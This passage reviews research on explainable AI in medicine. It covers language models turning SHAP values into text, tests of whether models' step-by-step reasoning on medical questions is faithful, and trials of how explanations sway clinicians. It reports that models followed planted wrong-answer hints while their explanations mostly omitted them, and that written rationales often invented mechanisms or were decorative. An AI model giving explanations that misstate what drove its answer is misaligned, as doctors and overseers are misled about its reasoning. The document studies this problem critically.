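*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early open-source system that used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into text. The input to such systems is usually a short table. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system for irregular heart rhythms in which the language model receives the prediction, the predictive model's confidence and the baseline, plus a line for each leading variable with its name, measured value, SHAP value and direction.

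Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, predict which psychiatric patients will return to an emergency department within 30 days. The language model that writes their explanations also receives averages for all patients, so an explanation can include the fact that a patient's four visits in two months are far above the average of about one.

For the surgical patient, the table would contain her 18% risk, the 4% baseline and three lines: lactate 3.1 (+6.0), breathing rate 24 (+4.5) and systolic pressure 98 (+3.5). A writer might turn it into this:

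> This patient has an 18% risk of sepsis. The main reason is her lactate of 3.1, which is high because infection is depriving her tissues of oxygen. She is breathing faster to clear the resulting acid, and her low blood pressure suggests early septic shock.

The numbers, their order and their directions are correct, but the predictor used only three measurements. It did not use an infection, a shortage of oxygen or septic shock, and it would give the same 18% to a patient with those measurements who was bleeding internally. The language model added the mechanism from general medical knowledge, and a doctor who believed it might look for the bleeding too late.

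A sentence that kept to the table would read "Her lactate of 3.1 accounts for 6.0 of the 14 points". Even that omits the interactions, which the table does not list. So a reason can be unfaithful because of the attributions themselves, because the writer miscopied the table, or because the writer added something to it.

### How accurate the writers are

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed a way to score the copying automatically. A second language model extracts each claim from the text, and a simple program checks whether the claim gives the variable the right rank, direction and value. The method flagged all 60 texts that the researchers had based on scrambled tables. It also flagged eight of 60 texts written by people, only one of them wrongly.

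Four language models wrote reasons for predictions about football awards, credit risk and exam results. They gave the correct direction of each factor's effect at least 96% of the time and the correct rank of its importance 82% to 98% of the time. The scoring did not cover the explanations the models added, although the instructions had asked for them, so the text about the surgical patient's infection would get full marks.

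The researchers then reversed every sign in the tables, so that scoring goals, for example, lowered a team's chance of an award. The language models gave 15% to 31% of the signs in their original direction, depending on the model, whereas they got fewer than 4% wrong with the unaltered tables. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that language models tend towards a more plausible story when a table is unreasonable.

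In medicine, this tendency could hide the faults that an explanation should expose. For example, a language model describing the pneumonia model might list asthma as a danger, even though the pneumonia model treats it as lowering risk. Doctors would not question that sentence, so the fault would go undiscovered.

Repeated checking removes many copying errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 texts, 40 of them about diabetes or stroke, and found errors in about 30. A checker model named each faulty variable and the type of error, and a writer model then rewrote the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, three faulty texts remained after two rewrites. When the checker also gave detailed instructions on how to fix each error, nine remained instead of three.

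Ahmed and colleagues had a medical student and a graduate student independently check 100 explanations against the patient records, the SHAP rankings and the population statistics. Both judged 99 accurate, which is good evidence that the language model copied its inputs correctly. The raters also checked whether each explanation agreed with medical knowledge, but an explanation can describe a medically sound mechanism that played no part in the prediction.

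Automatic graders can misjudge explanations written by language models. *Explingo* (2024) uses language models both to write explanations and to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The grader scored some explanations incorrectly because they used comparative words such as "larger" or covered complex subjects.

### When the writer knows more than the predictor

Giving a language model additional information makes its explanations richer but harder to check. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) used 18 variables and coded medical terms to predict deaths among intensive-care patients with acute heart failure. They gave the language model the SHAP values, the patient's clinical notes and a collection of medical knowledge. Its explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone.

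Such text may appeal partly for reasons unrelated to the prediction, as with the concept names in the Temporal Island study. A detail from the notes can be true and useful to the doctor even if the predictor did not use the notes.

In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that had to infer the reasons for a prediction from the patient's data and the predicted risk of death, without any attributions. They compared its factors with the top three SHAP variables by dividing the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors across both lists. Two lists of three with one factor in common would score 1/5, or 0.2. The average score was 0.171, and half of the explanations shared no factors with the SHAP list.

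A second version worked in four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines. Its explanations scored 0.762 for use of guidelines, up from 0.143, and slightly higher than before for plausibility. Their overlap with SHAP fell to 0.077. The comparison covered only 14 patients and one small language model, so the drop in overlap could be due to chance. Still, it shows how an explanation can improve medically without describing the basis of the prediction any better.

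### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can also make the prediction itself and explain it. It reads the notes and results, and often writes out its reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. It can misread the record, as any reader can. The reasoning can also be correct in every detail and still have no effect on the answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, and the changes corrected wrong answers at least as often as they made right answers wrong. This is a fairly weak test, because an answer supported by two good reasons may not change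 when either one is removed.

In their other experiment, whose results are harder to dismiss, they added a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and about half of Claude's did. Hospital records contain many similar hints. If a colleague has written "possible sepsis" in the notes, a language model might predict sepsis because of that note but cite the patient's lactate level as its reason.

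In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed facts in medical exam questions. They reversed the severity of a condition, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or altered the patient's age or sex. In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic kind, but the model still reasoned about the acute kind and gave the same answer.

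Eleven models gave reasoning that could be examined when questions were altered. In 72.9% of these tests, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. This share ranged from 26% to 96% across models. Keeping the answer was often reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 altered questions found almost none in which the right answer had clearly changed. But a doctor would expect the reasoning to mention the new fact, and it did so only 10.5% of the time.

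A model might take a new fact into account without mentioning it, so Xu and colleagues ran two more tests that do not depend on how the reasoning is worded. Across 14 models, cutting or corrupting the reasoning typically left accuracy unchanged. Nine of the models also answered about as accurately when told to skip the reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues call a model's written reasoning decorative when it does not drive the answer. They call it "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning may still help a doctor notice a mistake, for example if it cites a test the patient never had.

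These results come from multiple-choice questions, which the models may have seen in training. Most of Xu's models were small, and none of the models in either study was among the strongest available in late 2026. A hospital would need to repeat the tests on its own model and records.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified internal concepts that a model used both when it wrote out its reasoning and when it answered directly. They removed these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The effect varied greatly across layers and was largest in the middle to late ones. They conclude that finding shared concepts is not enough, because those concepts may have little influence on the answer.

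*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, presents evidence that language models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. If that holds for alerts, a doctor could use the explanations to learn when a model is likely to go wrong, even if the explanations omit much of its calculation.

### REVEAL, a test on clinical notes

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes REVEAL, a system that uses language models to predict type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. REVEAL gives a patient's last two notes to a model with 8 billion parameters, which makes ten separate predictions, each with an explanation. A smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, scores how likely each prediction is to be correct. The final prediction is a majority vote among those with the highest scores.

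The researchers compared REVEAL with models that give no reasons, including HiTGNN, a neural network that reads a timeline of events extracted from the notes. The table shows the AUROC on records from a private hospital and from MIMIC-IV.

| Model | Written reasons | Private hospital | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion model alone | Yes | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| REVEAL | Yes | 0.580 | 0.531 |
| 1-billion model trained on the task | No | 0.651 | 0.644 |
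| HiTGNN | No | 0.722 | 0.675 |

REVEAL was barely better than chance on MIMIC-IV. It did find more of the future diabetes cases than the 8-billion-parameter model alone, 61% compared with 54% at the private hospital. Written reasons came with considerably lower accuracy here, although a larger model trained on the task might narrow the gap.

The smaller model learned to recognise correct predictions, so an attempt that reached the right answer for bad reasons counted as a success in its training. Each explanation also describes only one of the ten attempts and cannot account for the vote.

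A senior endocrinologist judged a small set of patients from the same two notes, then judged the patients again after reading REVEAL's explanations. The explanations never changed the endocrinologist's mind. Chaturvedi and colleagues published four of the cases.

One patient was a 40-year-old woman whom REVEAL rated as high risk. The explanation cited a glucose of 106, slightly above normal, under the heading "hypertriglyceridemia" (too much fat in the blood). It also listed a raised muscle enzyme, high blood pressure, asthma, a cough and advice to stop taking a decongestant. The specialist agreed that her risk was rising but did not consider it high yet. He or she called the glucose point inaccurate and doubted the point about the decongestant. The records did not show a later diagnosis of diabetes.

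REVEAL rated another patient as low risk for diabetes because his long-term blood sugar was normal, even though his body mass index was 55.7. The explanation dismissed his severe obesity partly because it had not worsened much. The specialist thought his obesity and Hispanic ethnicity deserved more weight, and the patient did develop diabetes.

An explanation could also contain an error when REVEAL and the specialist agreed. Both rated a third patient as high risk because of obesity and family history, but REVEAL's explanation wrongly put her body mass index of 33.4 in obesity class 2, which starts at 35.

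The review tested whether the reasons were medically sound but could not show whether they were faithful, because nobody changed the glucose or body mass index and reran the model. The 8-billion-parameter model's general statements were inconsistent. When the researchers gave it only a patient's race, ethnicity or sex, it sometimes claimed that diabetes was more common in white people than in black people and sometimes claimed the opposite.

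### Checking a written reason

A hospital can check written reasons in several ways, and each check finds a different kind of error.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Link each statement to a dated entry in the record | Invented, misquoted or outdated facts | True facts that did not affect the prediction |
| Forbid facts outside a supplied list | Added diagnoses, mechanisms and treatments | Errors and gaps in the list |
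| Change a cited fact and run the model again | Cited facts that make no difference | Influences that the text does not mention |

Linking statements to the record is the easiest check for a doctor to use, because clicking "lactate 3.1" can open the result and its time. The raters in the psychiatric study did something similar by hand when they looked for unsupported claims, such as claims of homelessness that were not backed by the record. But the glucose of 106 and the raised muscle enzyme in the REVEAL case were presumably real results, so links to them would have made a weak explanation look well supported.

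A closed list works best when the language model only writes up another model's prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a system for pain relief after surgery in which the language model receives only the predictions and SHAP values, and is instructed not to add new diagnoses, treatment advice or claims about causes. These restrictions would rule out the infection in the surgical patient's text, as well as any mention of a characteristic that the predictor never received, such as the patient's sex in some models. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) points out that such mentions can come only from the language model.

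A language model may not follow an instruction to use only the list, so software still has to compare the finished text with it. The list may also be misleading. If its "lactate" line includes the effect of the test being ordered at night, a model that follows the instruction exactly will still give the test result as the reason. And if the text may contain only what is on the list, a template like MYCIN's can serve much of the same purpose without inventing anything.

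When a language model makes the prediction, a list of permitted facts can keep it from inventing facts but cannot show which ones it used. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the general point that checklists verify what an explanation states, not why the model stated it. Testing why requires changing something and running the model again.

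Suppose a language model reads the surgical patient's notes, predicts sepsis and cites her lactate of 3.1. The hospital's data staff change the result to 1.4 and repeat the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the model may not have used the lactate, or a nurse's note may still mention "rising lactate", in which case staff have to change the note too. If the prediction changes, the cause could be random variation, since some models give different answers to the same record, so staff need to run each version several times. A consistent change shows that the lactate affected the prediction, but not that the model connected it with infection.

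This test also covers only the facts that the explanation cites. In the experiment with hints, the explanations usually left out the most important influence. To find such an influence, staff would have to change facts that the explanation leaves out, starting with likely influences such as a colleague's suspicion, an antibiotic order or a test ordered at three in the morning. An intensive-care record has far too many entries for staff to check them all this way.

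Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves what doctors do, and researchers have to test that on doctors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* did so with 101 radiologists.

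## What doctors do with the reasons they are given

Researchers who test explanations on doctors measure several outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while worsening another. Acceptance is how often doctors follow the advice. Accuracy is how often their final decision is right. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. It influences what doctors do, but a doctor who trusts a model in general can still overrule it for one patient.

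### How far advice moves a decision

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

Suppose a sonographer judges from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 30 weeks old. She then sees the model's estimate of 26 weeks and settles on 27. The weight of advice is (30 − 27)/(30 − 26) = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the model's estimate, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

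The number does not show whether she was right to move, because that depends on the fetus's true age. If the fetus is really 26.5 weeks old, moving towards the model spared her a large error, but if it is 31 weeks old, the move increased her error from one week to four. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. They count moving towards the model as appropriate reliance if the model was closer to the truth, and as over-reliance if it was further away.

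Under their definition, over-reliance depends on the sonographer's choice to rely on the model, regardless of whether her final estimate improves. If the true age is 28.4 weeks, she over-relied, because the model's error of 2.4 weeks was larger than her own error of 1.6 weeks. Yet her final estimate is off by 1.4 weeks, which is slightly better than her first estimate.

Greater acceptance is a gain only if doctors still reject the advice when it is wrong. The hospital in the first section had 128 alerts, 32 true and 96 false. The table shows three hypothetical ways staff might respond. A decision is correct if staff act on a true alert or dismiss a false one.

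| Alert | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Acceptance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 16 | 48 | 50% | 50% |
| Persuasive reason | 24 | 72 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Reason that exposes false alerts | 24 | 24 | 37.5% | 75% |

Doctors accept alerts most often when given the persuasive reason and least often when given the best one. With the persuasive reason, they catch eight more patients with sepsis, which may be worth 24 more wasted responses. But the hospital could get the same result without any explanation by telling staff to respond to three alerts in four.

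### Advice about blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment on doctors' acceptance of software advice. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations read descriptions of patients, made a decision, saw the software's advice and decided again. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms.

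Doctors accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation. The average weight of advice rose at every level of seniority, although the rise among fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) could have been due to chance.

| Doctors | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
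| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Surgical departments barely responded, with weights of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58. Scores for usability, trust and satisfaction rose along with acceptance.

The experiment compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, so it shows that a clinical explanation moves doctors towards the software's answer, but not whether that answer was right for the patient. The third format also contained everything in the second, so the extra acceptance may have come from the additional text, the clinical wording, or both. A language model can write fluent clinical wording for a wrong prediction as easily as for a right one, so a hospital that chose its format by acceptance alone might choose the kind of alert in the second row of the table of alerts.

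### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues did measure accuracy. Nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart: first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation.

The explanation paired parts of the new image with similar parts of training images, like the prototype networks that Rudin favours for images. The researchers had also pruned the model so that a short list of comparisons would cover more of its reasoning. Four comparisons accounted for 80% of that reasoning on average, up from 42% before pruning.

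| Outcome | Unaided | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimate clearly helped the clinicians. The explanation made them slightly more confident but had no other statistically significant effect. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

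Individual results varied widely around the average. With the explanation, six of the ten clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. One of the clinicians who got worse said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Nothing the researchers had asked about beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit.

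The study had ten participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The explanation always came in the third round, so practice may account for some of the improvement in that round. Sonographers normally measure the fetus's head instead of judging its age by eye, so nobody in the study was an expert at the task.

### When the advice is wrong

An explanation should be most valuable when the model is wrong, because a doctor who sees that the model relied on something irrelevant can discard its answer. In 2023 Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published a randomised experiment that tested this with deliberately biased models and written cases of hospital patients. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making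 in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, lists the experiment among those in which explanations made no difference to performance.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a larger experiment that distinguished correct advice from incorrect, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin, with and without AI. They saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the regions that mattered, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by the language model GPT-4V.

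The members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The model classified ten of each person's 12 images correctly. Without AI, people were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows the percentage-point change in their accuracy with AI in the 2025 version of the study.

| Format | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
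| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. Here the model was right 83% of the time, so the written explanation improved overall accuracy even though it made people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

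The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by about 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points).

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. Their average was highest without one, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

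Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. This is hard to judge because the physicians started out right in only one case in nine, which left little room for bad advice to lower their accuracy. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the model has over-relied on it, but her accuracy for that case stays at zero.

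A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence, because the students did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the model was right. This fits a worry that some hospital staff express in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, that novices will simply follow what the system displays.

The written explanations did help physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague, even if the explanation has not improved their first answer.

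### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The experiment with 101 American radiologists produced a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

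| Output | Model's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% or 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% or 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong answers with a correct explanation and the second for wrong answers with a faulty one. The step-by-step format never produced a wrong answer with a correct explanation.

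The 12.2-point gain combines the benefit of the answer with the benefit of the reasoning. The comparison with the short answer isolates the reasoning better, and it showed a gain of 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). It doesn't fully isolate the reasoning, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got one more of the 20 cases right. That case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

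Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's answers and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the group no longer did significantly better. In those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the short answer. The researchers point out that the second analysis discards the cases in which the AI made the most difference.

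They think that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. The figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a short answer and a faulty explanation (30.6%). The 30.4% comes from only four cases, because the model was right about the other 16.

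There is also little sign that the radiologists checked the model's reasoning. When the model's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% of the time if it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis once they saw it, regardless of the reasoning. Agreement is also an imprecise measure of influence, because it includes radiologists who would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

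### Why the two experiments point different ways

The skin and radiology experiments conflict partly because people report their results against different baselines. The 8.1-point loss for physicians is relative to a prediction without an explanation, whereas the 12.2-point gain for radiologists is relative to no AI. When both experiments are measured against the same baseline, their confidence intervals overlap, and a small benefit of 0.3 to 4.4 points would be compatible with both.

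The explanations were also produced differently. In the skin experiment, an image classifier made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it, whether or not the prediction was correct. All four formats presented the same classifier's answers, so the explanation could not improve them. For the radiologists, one language model produced both the answer and the reasoning, and asking for the reasoning may have improved the answer. Part of the radiologists' benefit may therefore have come from better advice rather than from understanding it.

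The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience and were working in their own field, while the physicians had an average of six years in practice and were working outside their speciality. The physicians also had only a single photograph to work from, without the patient's age, history or an examination. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. But the physicians' unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so many of them may have had no sound diagnosis to check it against.

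Whether readers could check the reasons may matter most. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows masses in the liver can look for them. The dermatology paragraphs rarely contained invented features, but they often included vague criteria only partly visible in the photograph. A physician could agree that a rash was red and scaly without knowing which of several red, scaly conditions it was.

### Whether the explanation lets the doctor check the answer

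Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld developed this last idea into a general account in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer, so describing how the model reasoned is not enough. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but anyone can see in seconds whether a drawn route crosses a wall.

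Fok and Weld think that in most decisions, no form of explanation lets people verify a model's prediction. For example, a doctor can read that lactate contributed 6.0 points to the surgical patient's 18% risk without learning whether the patient has sepsis.

The account fits the ultrasound experiment well. Part of an image can resemble a 30-week fetus without the fetus being 30 weeks old, and one clinician complained of comparisons with completely different stages of pregnancy. The account also fits the members of the public, who could see the edge of a mole but did not know how irregular it has to be to suggest cancer. They followed a fluent argument because they had no way to test it.

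Earlier studies of numerical attributions had similar results. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a chart of each factor's weight did not increase family doctors' trust in a cancer risk score or their use of it. In another, intensive-care doctors deciding on prescriptions gained nothing from attributions beyond what the prediction itself gave them.

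Doctors may not even know what such a chart measures. Rago and colleagues showed SHAP charts for the same cancer score to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Most of the students could name the most important factor, but only about one in four picked the correct description of the percentages from four options, which is what guessing would achieve. This is compatible with the almost perfect readings Watson and colleagues got from nurses and doctors, because someone can see which bar is longest without knowing what its length means.

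The radiology experiment is the hardest for Fok and Weld's account to explain. Step-by-step reasoning gave radiologists specific findings to check, so it should have helped them reject wrong answers. It helped them do this more than the list of five did, but not more than the short answer did, and errors in the reasoning did not lead them to reject a correct diagnosis. Either the radiologists did not check the findings, or the benefit came from something else.

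The account also risks being circular, because whenever an explanation improves decisions, a supporter can say that it must have made the answer easier to verify. A fair test would measure how quickly and reliably doctors can confirm an answer from each format, and then check whether those measurements predict their accuracy with AI. Neither the dermatology nor the radiology experiment was designed to do this.

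On this account, the better reasons for ward alerts are those that lead to a quick check, such as a note that the surgical patient's lactate result is old and worth repeating. A new result can show whether the alert is still warranted, although it can't prove that she does or does not have sepsis. A faithful report that the model had relied on the test being ordered at night would also be useful, because the doctor could look up who ordered it and why.

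### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors might resist wrong advice better if they had to commit to their own answer first. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants judge each image before seeing the prediction, while the others saw the prediction immediately and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. By the end, both groups had seen the same information and were about equally accurate. They differed by 2 points among the physicians and half a point among the public, and neither difference was significant.

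Whether participants saw the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own seemed to affect how they used the model. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only when the model was right. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. The researchers therefore recommend that doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the software's.

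That is weak evidence for a rule. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 percentage points is about four people. The "deferential" label is also a poor measure of deference when the task is so hard. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both of the two cases the model got wrong, and could then be labeled deferential.

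Other research favours showing the advice first. Jackson and colleagues found one study of the question, in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little effect. Early advice may change which diagnoses a doctor considers, which would explain both results. Good advice would then add the right diagnosis, while bad advice would anchor the doctor on a wrong one, so the better order would depend on how often the advice is right.

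An alert cannot always wait until staff have formed their own impression of a patient, because its purpose is to make them think of a patient they were not worrying about. A hospital could still hold back the reasons at first. The alert would name the patient, the nurse or doctor would look at her and record an impression, and the software would then show what had raised the score. Some of the physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted something similar. Staff would see the reasons later, which matters if they include an urgent result that nobody has seen.

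### The overall pattern, and how far it applies to wards

Two reviews from 2026 collect the wider evidence. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, reviewed 51 imaging studies, about two-thirds of which had ten clinicians or fewer. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

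| Review and outcome | Better | Mixed | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ud Din and colleagues: trust | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ud Din and colleagues: decisions | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ud Din and colleagues: resisting wrong advice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues: performance | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |

The two reviews seem to disagree about decisions partly because the more optimistic count includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. Some of the studies compared an AI with explanations against no AI. One that Ud Din and colleagues cite as positive tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heat map was added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the heat maps prompted were mistakes.

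Whether doctors resist wrong advice matters most for safety, but only six of the 51 imaging studies tested this directly. Two of the six found an improvement, and both used explanations designed to make doctors think harder. One presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. In a study with the opposite result, clinicians accepted 86% of predictions even when the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. These three studies had only 10 to 16 clinicians each, but they suggest that an alert's single line of evidence against sepsis may be worth including.

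Explanations can also improve how doctors respond to a model's advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations led doctors to accept more correct advice, and two in which explaining incorrect advice lowered doctors' trust in it. But in three studies, explanations made doctors more likely to accept incorrect advice, and in one of these, doctors also accepted more correct advice. Experts generally accepted less advice than novices, which protected them from the model's mistakes but also meant they benefited less from its correct advice.

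Very little of this research took place on a ward. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 29 used images or video, 12 used simulated AI, and two took place in real clinical settings. Only one followed doctors' use of the AI over time. Most ward alerts read patient records, but Ud Din and colleagues excluded tools that do this.

The biggest difference is how often the advice is right. The models in the skin and radiology experiments were right roughly 65% to 83% of the time, while the second Epic model's alerts were right 13% to 26% of the time in the multicentre test. If a written explanation swayed ward staff as much as it swayed the lay people who judged moles, and one alert in four was correct, accuracy would rise by 4.8 points on the correct alerts and fall by 6.5 points on the wrong ones, a net loss of about 3.7 points across all alerts. Nurses and doctors are not lay people,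 so the true figure could be quite different. But the calculation shows how a format that improves decisions in an experiment could worsen them on a ward.

Unlike the participants, ward staff can examine the patient, repeat a test or wait an hour, so they can check more than someone looking at a photograph. But they have less time. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, time limits made unaided clinicians less accurate. Clinicians with AI maintained their accuracy by relying on it more, which works only when the AI is good.

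The few real deployments had mixed results. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays of patients with possible COVID-19 during routine work, and did not change their diagnoses. Another, across three centres, improved diagnosis significantly. Jackson and colleagues also cite two deployed systems, one for preventing blood clots in children and one for emergency triage. Clinicians rejected the systems' advice when it conflicted with their own first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

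## Whether tested performance can replace a reason, and what regulators ask for

If explanations often fail to improve doctors' decisions, a hospital might do better to ask how well an alert has performed in tests. The philosopher Alex John London takes this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. They used both drugs because patients got better. Medical theories have also often been wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation may be no safer than one with a good test record.

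Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, object to the explanations themselves. A heat map can show that a model relied on one part of an X-ray, but not what mattered in that part. Doctors tend to fill the gap by assuming that the model found what they would have looked for. Nobody can measure how wrong an explanation is for a single patient, so doctors cannot rely on it to judge whether a single prediction is right. Ghassemi and her co-authors would leave explanation methods mainly to developers looking for faults. They want hospitals to rely on validation, which means testing a model on patients it was not trained on, including patients at other hospitals.

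### What a tested average leaves open

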